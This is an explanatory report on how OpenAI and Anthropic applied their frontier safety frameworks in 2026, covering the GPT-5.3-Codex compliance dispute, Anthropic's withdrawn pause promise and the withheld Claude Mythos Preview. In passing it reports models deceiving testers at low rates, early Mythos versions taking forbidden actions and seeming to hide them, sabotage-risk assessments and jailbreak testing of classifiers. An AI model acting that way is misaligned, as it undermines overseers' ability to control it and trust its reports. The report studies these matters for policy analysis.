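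The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards. It argued that this also broke California's SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's answer in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. A spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on indirect tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

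The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

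OpenAI's reading is reasonable as a view of the danger, because a model that loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to complete a long act of sabotage. The "probably" in the 2025 commentary suggests that the text left some room for doubt. But OpenAI offered its reading on the day it needed it, and the reading depends on long-range autonomy, which the company cannot measure well. OpenAI says that it has no robust tests of this ability and uses substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer.

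Some results in the same document make it less certain that the model lacked the autonomy OpenAI had in mind, though they don't prove that the model had it. OpenAI itself took the simulated attacks as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult problems after tens of hours.

On the stricter reading, OpenAI probably could not have complied that day. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. The monitoring did suggest the model had little tendency to misbehave. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research likewise found low but nonzero rates of deception. It also found the model more able to sabotage AI research when instructed to.

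In February 2026, the California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no outcome appears to have become public since. OpenAI later applied its High cybersecurity safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to receive them.

### Proving danger or proving safety

How a developer responds to ambiguous evidence depends on what it has to prove. Suppose a company's evaluators believe there is a 40 percent chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. If the company must respond only when it has proved danger, and it counts a chance above 50 percent as proof, it releases the model with the safeguards it already has. If it must respond unless it has proved safety, and it counts a chance below 10 percent as proof, it has to add safeguards or hold the model back.

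Anthropic's policy required the company to rule out that a model had reached a trigger, but its survey question was better suited to showing that a model had reached one. If all 16 employees had shared the hypothetical evaluators' belief, each would have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model had reached the trigger.

OpenAI applied both standards to GPT-5.3-Codex. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but for long-range autonomy it relied on the model not having demonstrated the ability.

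Costs should influence where the line goes. Suppose the invented model will do 100 units of harm if it has crossed the threshold, and safeguards costing 10 units would prevent all of it. At a 40 percent chance that it has crossed, the expected harm is 40 units, so the safeguards are worth buying, as they would be at any chance above 10 percent. But if only 20 of the 100 units would fall on the company and the rest on the public, the company's own expected loss is 8 units, less than the safeguards cost. If it counts only its own losses, it should wait until the chance exceeds 50 percent.

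### The incentive not to declare a trigger

Real developers are in a similar position, because they both judge the test result and bear the burden of the response. The more burdensome the response, the more reason a developer has to find that its model falls short of the threshold. When results are unclear, this incentive can affect which answers even honest staff double-check, where they set a cut-off, or how they read a vague clause.

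Karnofsky, of Anthropic, writes that the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against theft by state-backed programmes once models reached either level. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

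Declaring that either trigger had been met could therefore have severely damaged Anthropic and, in his view, would have done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. But he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

Karnofsky had led the development of the new policy he was defending, in which Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and his account supports that change. But he was well placed to know, and a company has little reason to volunteer such an admission.

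GovAI, an outside group, makes the same argument and warns that a company's reluctance to declare triggers could mislead the public about the risk. Its researchers add that escape clauses create a similar problem. If a developer may go ahead when its model adds little to the danger that rivals already pose, it has a reason to understate how much its model adds.

Anthropic can reply by pointing to its record. It says that when it was unsure whether a model had passed a trigger, it applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution. It did so with ASL-3 in May 2025, and it followed the same logic with the sabotage report for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex is another example. In each case the company took on work or expense that it could have tried to avoid by insisting on proof that the model had passed the trigger.

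However, these were all precautions that the companies could readily take. Anthropic had prepared ASL-3 well in advance, and AI R&D-4 required little more than a written argument. CBRN-4 was a harder test of the precautionary approach, because its safeguards were undefined and Anthropic probably could not have implemented them. Anthropic acknowledged substantial uncertainty about CBRN-4 but kept the model at ASL-3. The experts' errors gave it a fair reason to do this, so the decision can be explained without the incentive. OpenAI applied the misuse safeguards it had spent months building, and interpreted its framework as not requiring the misalignment safeguards it had not finished. These few decisions cannot establish a pattern, but they are what we would expect if the incentive argument were right.

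An outside judge would not face the same incentive. METR came closest to that role for Opus 4.6, but it began its official review on 6 March, a month after the release. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it did not use the veto or remove anything from the text. METR wants future agreements to let the company only redact sensitive information.

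## Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause, February 2026

On 24 February 2026, in the same month it released Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a completely rewritten version 3.0. Since 2023 the company had promised to stop training a model, or withhold it, if it could not make the model safe enough. Version 3.0 limits that promise to two situations, both of which depend on what Anthropic's rivals are doing.

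Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, calls this its biggest change. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards it had switched on in May 2025, so models already on sale lost no protection. The change applied to more dangerous models, whose safeguards Anthropic had not yet built.

### The wording in 2023, 2024 and 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described levels of capability and the safeguards each would need. According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It made a narrow exception for emergencies.

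In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic gave itself more freedom over how it tested models and what counted as adequate protection. For example, it could now go six months between full rounds of testing instead of three. But it kept the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable.

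Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains no such sentence. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will apply regardless of what other companies do from a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

GovAI points out that Anthropic's starting point has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

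Two promises to delay remain, and both concern "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, a model was "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the pace of 2018 to 2024.

If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will also delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

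Neither promise covers the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a rival is close behind and has weaker safeguards. Both also require evidence about models that other companies may not have released. Anthropic expects that it will often not know enough to tell whether either promise applies.

### What Anthropic still promises alone

Version 3.0 covers four kinds of dangerous ability. For each, Anthropic sets its own plans beside what it thinks every leading developer should do.

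| What the model can do | Anthropic's plan, whatever its rivals do | Recommendation to the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the weights become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams make new kinds of these weapons | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the threat | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security at RAND's level 4 |
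| Sabotage important work that people entrust to it | Publish its abilities, its tendencies and how Anthropic monitors it | Make a strong argument that it will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Research stronger security, log all critical AI development, test the model's alignment and publish the findings | Make strong arguments about attackers backed by leading states, the developer's own staff and the model itself |

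The promise in the top row is the firmest because Anthropic already has those protections. Most of its plans in the bottom row are projects, and it could complete them all without showing that the model was safe. The company says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about AI this advanced. It also dropped its promise to write an affirmative case once a model could replace an entry-level researcher.

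Anthropic replaced the promise with more disclosure. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal model that poses significantly more risk. In each report, it must state whether it has crossed one of the thresholds, whether its safeguards meet the standard it recommends to the industry, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

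Anthropic will also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment and safeguards. It calls these goals ambitious but achievable, and says they are "not hard commitments". It will grade its own progress and try not to lower goals merely because it cannot reach them.

Under these rules, Anthropic must publicly disclose a gap between its safeguards and its own recommendations, but it doesn't have to close the gap before going ahead. If it decides to proceed with a high-risk model partly because rivals' models are already dangerous, it must report how it compares with those rivals, how the comparison influenced its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the company's directors, must approve the report.

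GovAI thinks the reports are a real improvement, especially because they cover internal models. It objects that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a model is highly capable and the report is heavily redacted. GovAI's researchers suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept easily and without outside help, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its unconditional promises.

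### Safeguards that Anthropic never specified

The old promise was weak in practice because Anthropic had not worked out what it would need to do to avoid a pause. In 2023 it left ASL-4 and higher levels for later, when it expected to understand the more capable models better, but promised that before reaching each new level it would define the one after it. In March 2025, in version 2.1, it dropped the promise to prepare the next level's tests in advance, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct groups. Two months later it activated ASL-3.

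Anthropic had also hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels, the danger would be obvious to everyone and governments would help to organise the response. By early 2026 it had concluded that governments were acting slowly on AI safety and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

Security shows the difficulty most clearly. RAND grades a company's security by the strongest attacker it could probably stop:

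- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professionals who look for easy targets.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 stops routine operations by the most capable hacking organisations, chiefly those of powerful states.
- Level 5 stops the operations to which those organisations give top priority.

RAND judges level 5 "currently not possible", so a company cannot reach it simply by spending more. Anthropic quotes RAND's view that reaching it "will likely require assistance from the national security community".

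RAND's remark is strong evidence about level 5, but GovAI equates the old ASL-4 security standard with level 4, and Anthropic's recommendations in version 3.0 also call for roughly level 4. The remark therefore doesn't prove that the next step was impossible. The main evidence that it was impossible is Karnofsky's judgement that Anthropic could not protect its weights from state-backed programmes in time without something close to a pause. He thinks the measures needed against the best-resourced states are incompatible, in the near term, with developing AI quickly. Even if he is right, the old policy called for Anthropic to develop AI more slowly in that case.

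Anthropic could have avoided the problem by writing an ASL-4 standard that it knew it could meet. It says it considered this but decided that doing so "would undermine the intended spirit of the RSP". This is a good reason, because a company that defines a safeguard by what it can manage in time for its next release will always comply, and the public will not learn whether the safeguard is enough for the danger.

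Karnofsky argues that staff who can't reach a target may neglect improvements they could have made. Making Claude hard to jailbreak was an ambitious target that turned out to be achievable, and he believes Anthropic would not have done it as well without something like the RSP. The ASL-3 security standard was more confusing. On one interpretation it was achievable but not very ambitious, and on another it was ambitious but, he thought, out of reach. The safeguards for the next levels were not close to achievable.

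His solution was to separate three jobs that the old policy combined. The recommendations now describe what would make AI safe, the Risk Reports assess the current level of risk, and the Roadmap sets goals that staff can achieve. But the recommendations still give developers no measurable standard. A developer must make a "strong argument", and Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly over what counts as good risk assessment. Anthropic would prefer that third parties judge the arguments, as Karnofsky says drug regulators do with new medicines, but each developer would judge its own until such a body exists.

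### The argument from competition

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that one company cannot control the total risk from AI. If a careful developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful developer no longer has the most advanced models to study, and it loses influence over what other companies and governments do. The world could end up less safe than if that developer had kept going. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

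Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic and its present rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would be better off if both held back but is tempted to break the agreement. Anthropic's critics worried that dropping its promise would show others that it was ready to break such an agreement. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders have no wish to join a pause and would treat any pause by a competitor as an opportunity.

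An invented example shows how much this argument depends on the length of the pause. Companies A and B work at the same speed. A finishes a dangerous model on 1 January, and B will finish an equally dangerous one on 1 April. B never slows down, and in the first version of the example it never adds adequate safeguards. Each month that year in which attackers can use at least one dangerous model without adequate safeguards counts as one unit of danger.

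Suppose A needs two months to build its safeguards. If it releases the model immediately and adds them in March, attackers can use A's model in January and February and B's from April to December, for a total of 11 units of danger. If A pauses for two months instead, the total falls to 9 and A is still a month ahead of B.

Suppose the safeguards take six months. If A releases the model immediately, attackers have an unprotected model all year, which makes 12 units. If A pauses until July, the total is again 9. The pause prevents three units, all before April. From April to July it prevents none, because attackers can use B's model, and by July A is three months behind.

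On these numbers, even the long pause is better than no pause. Not pausing could be better only if A's lead had some benefit. For example, if staying ahead let A develop good safeguards and persuade B to adopt them from September, attackers would have an unprotected model from January to August, or 8 units, compared with 9 for the six-month pause. If B adopted the safeguards from October, the totals would be equal, and if B adopted them any later, the pause would be better.

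The case against a long pause depends on how much a leading company can influence the others. Anthropic has some evidence that it can influence its rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed its first policy with similar ones, and some companies built biological-weapons classifiers like Anthropic's. But rivals could adopt those measures without losing much time or money, and they may not copy safeguards that would force them to slow down.

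The example also assumes that A's unprotected model adds no risk once B's is available. This is roughly right for misuse, because an attacker can choose either model. It is wrong for the danger that a model escapes its developer's control, because every unsafe model adds its own chance of disaster. In that case, A's pause reduces the total risk even after B has caught up.

In the six-month case, A could instead pause until B caught up in April and then release its model. This also gives 9 units, and it leaves A level with B instead of behind. Anthropic promises something close to this when it has a clear lead. But that promise requires clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" have a comparable model, and Anthropic doesn't say how long "soon" is. If "soon" includes three months, Anthropic has not promised even the two-month pause.

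Some critics reject the division of companies into careful and careless. They argue that a developer is careful because of what it does, so one that takes the same risks as a reckless rival to keep pace is no longer careful. Anthropic can answer that it will still have better safeguards than that rival. That is true of its ASL-3 protections, but it has promised much less for more dangerous models.

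### Escape clauses before version 3.0

The worry about competitors predated 2026. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original idea for these policies, and METR recommended some flexibility in its first article about them in 2023, in case other companies rushed ahead. A developer using this flexibility was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

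Anthropic's first escape clause was much narrower. It applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped them, and AI would help to stop them. Under that clause, Anthropic could not have loosened its restrictions merely because an ordinary competitor had poorer safeguards.

In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic made the clause much broader and put it in a footnote. GovAI reports that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In return, Anthropic said it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

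OpenAI added its own clause, with stricter conditions, to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another leading developer produces a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

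The two companies differ most over timing. Anthropic could act when a rival was about to pass a threshold, but OpenAI has to wait until the rival has passed it. OpenAI's last condition also sets a minimum standard, which falls if the worst competitor lowers its own. Both companies would have to judge a rival's model and its safeguards, and a company that is falling behind has a reason to judge them harshly.

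Anthropic could have kept its promise and used the escape clause when it needed it. Karnofsky says this would not obviously have been wrong, but he leaned against it, partly because the old policy still shaped daily work. Teams had to decide whether to spend their time on safeguards they could finish or on ones that would in theory make the risk very low. He also thought the Risk Reports would suffer if Anthropic constantly had to argue either that its models were below the thresholds or that its safeguards were sufficient.

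GovAI compares three choices Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, in which case, by its own account, it would have lost its place at the front. It could have kept the promise and invoked the clause, which would have given it an incentive to claim that its models added little risk. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and added other measures. GovAI's researchers prefer the last option, though the new policy did not remove the incentive they worried about. Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that its model adds little to the danger from others, but it must now make that argument in public and get the approval of its board and the Trust.

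### The dispute over broken trust

Many people had understood the old promise as binding. One outside critic said that Anthropic employees had described the policy more than a dozen times as a way for the company to bind itself against later temptation. According to this critic, employees had contrasted the policy with vaguer assurances that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward, and had invited outsiders to hold the company to it. Another critic said that people had made career decisions because of the promise.

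Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get this impression, and wishes the first policy had not given it so strongly. But he was surprised that people offered so few specific examples of who had promised what, and of who had made important decisions as a result. He says a voluntary pause was never a core aim of the policies, which were meant to push companies to build safeguards, to test practices that governments could later require, and to create agreement about the risks.

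His critics quoted his earlier writing against him. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, he had defined an if-then commitment without making the promise to delay depend on what competitors did. He replied that he had always expected such commitments to work by leading to regulation, and that the primer also discussed escape clauses.

The text supports both sides. In a footnote to the second version, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards. But it put the promise on the first page, and readers could reasonably take that page as the company's position. GovAI, which largely accepts Anthropic's reasons for the change, says that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

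A deeper objection is that a company cannot bind itself with a document it is free to rewrite. If Anthropic pauses only when its leaders think it should, their opinion is the real condition and the capability trigger adds little. Karnofsky replies that the policy was hard to rewrite. He first pushed for the change in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. He would like future changes to meet some resistance, though less than this one did, and he thinks people should judge them on their merits rather than assume that loosening a promise is bad.

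A year's delay constrains a company whose models improve every few months, but only if the company hasn't started early. Nobody outside Anthropic could stop the change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, so outsiders who relied on the promise had no part in the decision. Anthropic changed the policy before the promise required it to pause.

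In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable. He thought it had broken its commitments but credited it for admitting this. He wrote that breaking them officially showed more integrity than breaking them silently later, and was much better than changing the policy just before a release.

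Critics also thought Anthropic was giving up its best chance to convince the world of AI's dangers, since it would be hard to dismiss a company that gave up revenue because its own model was too dangerous. GovAI agrees that a pause would have been a credible signal and might have spurred others to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptably high but explains why it is going ahead would not have the same effect.

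Karnofsky believes that a pause in the political climate of early 2026 would have backfired, making Anthropic look deluded and alarmist and probably making it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit staff. He also argues that an offer to stop racing is most credible from the developer in the lead, since nobody can suspect it of making the offer to avoid losing. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause, and has written a private document about when one would be justified. But he objects to promising one in advance, especially for the moment when Anthropic first believes that its models are dangerous. He expects Anthropic to reach that belief well before it can convince anyone else.

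His argument about timing is convincing, since Anthropic's ambiguous test results had done little to persuade anyone. But no leading developer had tried such a pause when he wrote, so he and his critics were both guessing how the public would react. And if he can describe in private when a pause would be right, Anthropic could publish at least an outline of those conditions. Outsiders could then compare its later decisions with that outline, even if the company made no promise.

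GovAI's researchers were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They were less worried than others about the lost promise, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. On balance, they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in its policy that it will not follow. They fear that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding the new reports.

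They also argue that if, as Anthropic says, no company can act alone, the answer is regulation that covers all of them, and they think Anthropic was doing less to obtain it than its reasoning implied. Karnofsky wants the new policy to recommend measures that governments could enact if political will increased. He thinks that, for now, governments will more readily require practices that companies already follow. He agrees that society cannot leave the matter to the companies.

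The quarrel was still going on in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described an acrimonious split at that time between the company and the safety movement that had helped to create it. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, reports that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed a statement led by the center about the severe risks of Anthropic's work. These disputes covered much more than the pause promise, so they cannot show how much of the lost trust was due to its withdrawal.

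### What Anthropic changed after February

Anthropic had revised the policy four times by July 2026 but had not restored the promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the changes.

| Version | Main changes that bear on pausing and oversight |
|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Anthropic states that it may pause even where the policy does not require it, and clarifies the threshold for automated research |
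| 3.2, 29 April | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, 26 May | A new definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, 8 July | A new definition of the threshold for automated research, and fewer employees entitled to see unredacted Risk Reports |

The April change came closest to the old promise. Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even in situations that its promises about competitors do not cover. It said it had always been free to do this and was only clarifying the point. The addition gives outsiders some information about the company's intentions but does not oblige it to pause.

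A more substantial change gave the Trust a say over outside review. In February, such a review was compulsory only for a highly capable model with a heavily redacted report. Since April, the Trust has been able to ask for one at any time, though Anthropic may keep the result private.

In May, Anthropic rewrote the biological threshold that had been hard to judge for Opus 4.6. The February wording covered a model that could "significantly help" well-supported teams to make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The new wording covers a model that can replace scarce experts, allowing a well-funded team to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. Anthropic also lowered the level of harm to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new wording is more concrete, but a model that speeds up experts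 without replacing them may no longer count. The response to reaching the threshold did not change and still includes no pause.

The definition of automated research matters more for pausing because it also determines which models are "highly capable", and therefore when Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay begin to apply. Since July, Anthropic has considered the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. It is not met if AI tools only keep progress from slowing, however much work the tools do. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement and has found this difficult to define.

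The non-binding Roadmap has produced some results. In February, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, using an automated system. That month Anthropic also added a plan to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

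On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

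The closest trigger in the old policy was AI R&D-5, for which Karnofsky had seen no achievable safeguards. If the old promise had still applied to a model at that level, Anthropic would have had to build protection it did not have, stop, or use its escape clause. Under version 3.4, it could announce that it had met the threshold and continue, unless its evidence about rivals triggered one of the two remaining promises. Karnofsky had predicted that a company would find it easier to admit meeting a threshold if doing so did not force it to stop, and the filing fits his prediction. It also fits the critics' complaint, since Anthropic had now declared that it met its most serious trigger, and that alone did not oblige it to pause. Anthropic did delay its next training run later that month, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented the company's actions as voluntary.

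## A finished model kept from the public: Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it had no plans for a general release. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to crash a system or take control of it.

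Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the company's access programme, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone undetected for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently and described it in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* as a step up over previous frontier models.

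Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start over attackers. It named eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and let more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software use the model. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Classifiers monitored for three kinds of request: those that are almost never innocent, such as building a computer worm; those that are sometimes innocent, such as developing an exploit; and ordinary searches for flaws. The classifiers did not block any of these requests, because defenders need to do much of this work. Protection against misuse therefore depended mainly on which organisations Anthropic chose.

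In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz called Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had at first kept from the public entirely. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 out of general caution, whereas Anthropic had a specific harm in mind and test results to support its concern.

### No written trigger required the decision

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Neither version 3.0 of that policy nor any earlier version had a threshold for cyber operations. GovAI points out that earlier versions listed cyber operations only as an ability under "active assessment", and that version 3.0 dropped even that reference without explanation. GovAI's researchers suggest that Anthropic may have thought cyberattacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The policy focuses on the most severe harms, such as threats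 to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

Anthropic published version 3.0 on 24 February, the same day it made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff. The timing may be a coincidence.

Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be low for the dangers that its policy did cover. It thought the risk from new kinds of biological weapon would remain low even after a general release. Its policy would therefore have allowed it to sell the model to any customer, as long as its usual biological safeguards were in place. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, which counts a billion dollars of damage as catastrophic, and a large cyberattack could cause that much. But Anthropic explained its decision by what it had found in testing, and did not cite that framework.

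A list of triggers can therefore miss the ability that turns out to matter. Anthropic spent more than two years revising its thresholds for weapons and automated research, then used its judgement to withhold a model for a different reason. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act on a danger without having promised to do so.

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview without a written trigger for cybersecurity, while OpenAI had one and released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. At release, OpenAI rated the model High in this area but below Critical, according to SecurityBrief UK. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest yet.

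Triggers did not necessarily make OpenAI less careful. Under a rule like OpenAI's, Anthropic would still have had to withhold Mythos Preview in April, because it said it did not yet have adequate safeguards. But the rule would have changed how the restriction ended, because Anthropic would have needed a standard for the safeguards, however loosely worded, and outsiders could have compared the eventual release with it. Without a trigger, Anthropic alone decided when to start and stop withholding the model.

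### What continued while the model was withheld

Anthropic withheld the model from the public but not from its own staff. Before making the early version widely available inside the company, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, the first time it had held such a review. Staff then used the model extensively in their daily work. Technical employees who were surveyed estimated, on average, that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI.

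Internal use also carried risks. Anthropic reported that early versions had, on rare occasions, taken clearly forbidden actions, and that in even rarer cases its models had seemed to hide what they had done. In a separate assessment of sabotage risk, Anthropic judged the overall risk very low, but higher than for any earlier model.

Anthropic still stood to earn some revenue from the model. Once partners had used their free credits, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. They could also access it through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

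Some partners had been using the model for weeks before the announcement. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, objects that Anthropic's policy required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. Anthropic published one on 7 April, which was late if early access for partners counted as public deployment. The company seems to have counted from the announcement, although the announcement did not make the model any more available to the general public. The policy left room for this dispute because it did not define the stages between internal use and general release.

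Restricting access to Mythos Preview did not slow Anthropic's development of more capable models. By early June the company had released two more Opus models, 4.7 and 4.8, and had a successor to Mythos Preview ready.

### Nine weeks to a general release

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and limits it to selected partners |
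| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, its first model of this class for the general public |

Anthropic released a model of this class to the public 63 days after the announcement and 105 days after the first wide internal use.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) announced a rival model 16 days later, on 23 April, and developers could build it into their own software the next day. AISI tested GPT-5.5 and found its hacking ability similar to that of Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The programmer Simon Willison noted on 30 April that, unlike Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 was already available to anyone.

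But AISI had made that comparison with an early version of Anthropic's model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version, which completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. Like the networks in OpenAI's own tests, the simulations had no active defenders.

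*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about 15 sets of tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. It places the version that partners received about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. The ranges overlap, but the best estimate is that Anthropic was withholding a noticeably more dangerous model than the one OpenAI had released.

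Models that anyone can download were further behind. In July, AISI found that the strongest one it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. So in the spring, attackers who wanted abilities like those of Mythos Preview had to get past some company's safeguards.

### The safeguards added by June

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos Preview. On 2 June, it repeated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed them. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 and called the safeguards robust enough for general use.

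Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests.

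Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours testing the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. AISI made progress towards one during a short test. Anthropic said it aimed to make any remaining jailbreak take enough time and resources that the company could catch attackers before they used the jailbreak at scale.

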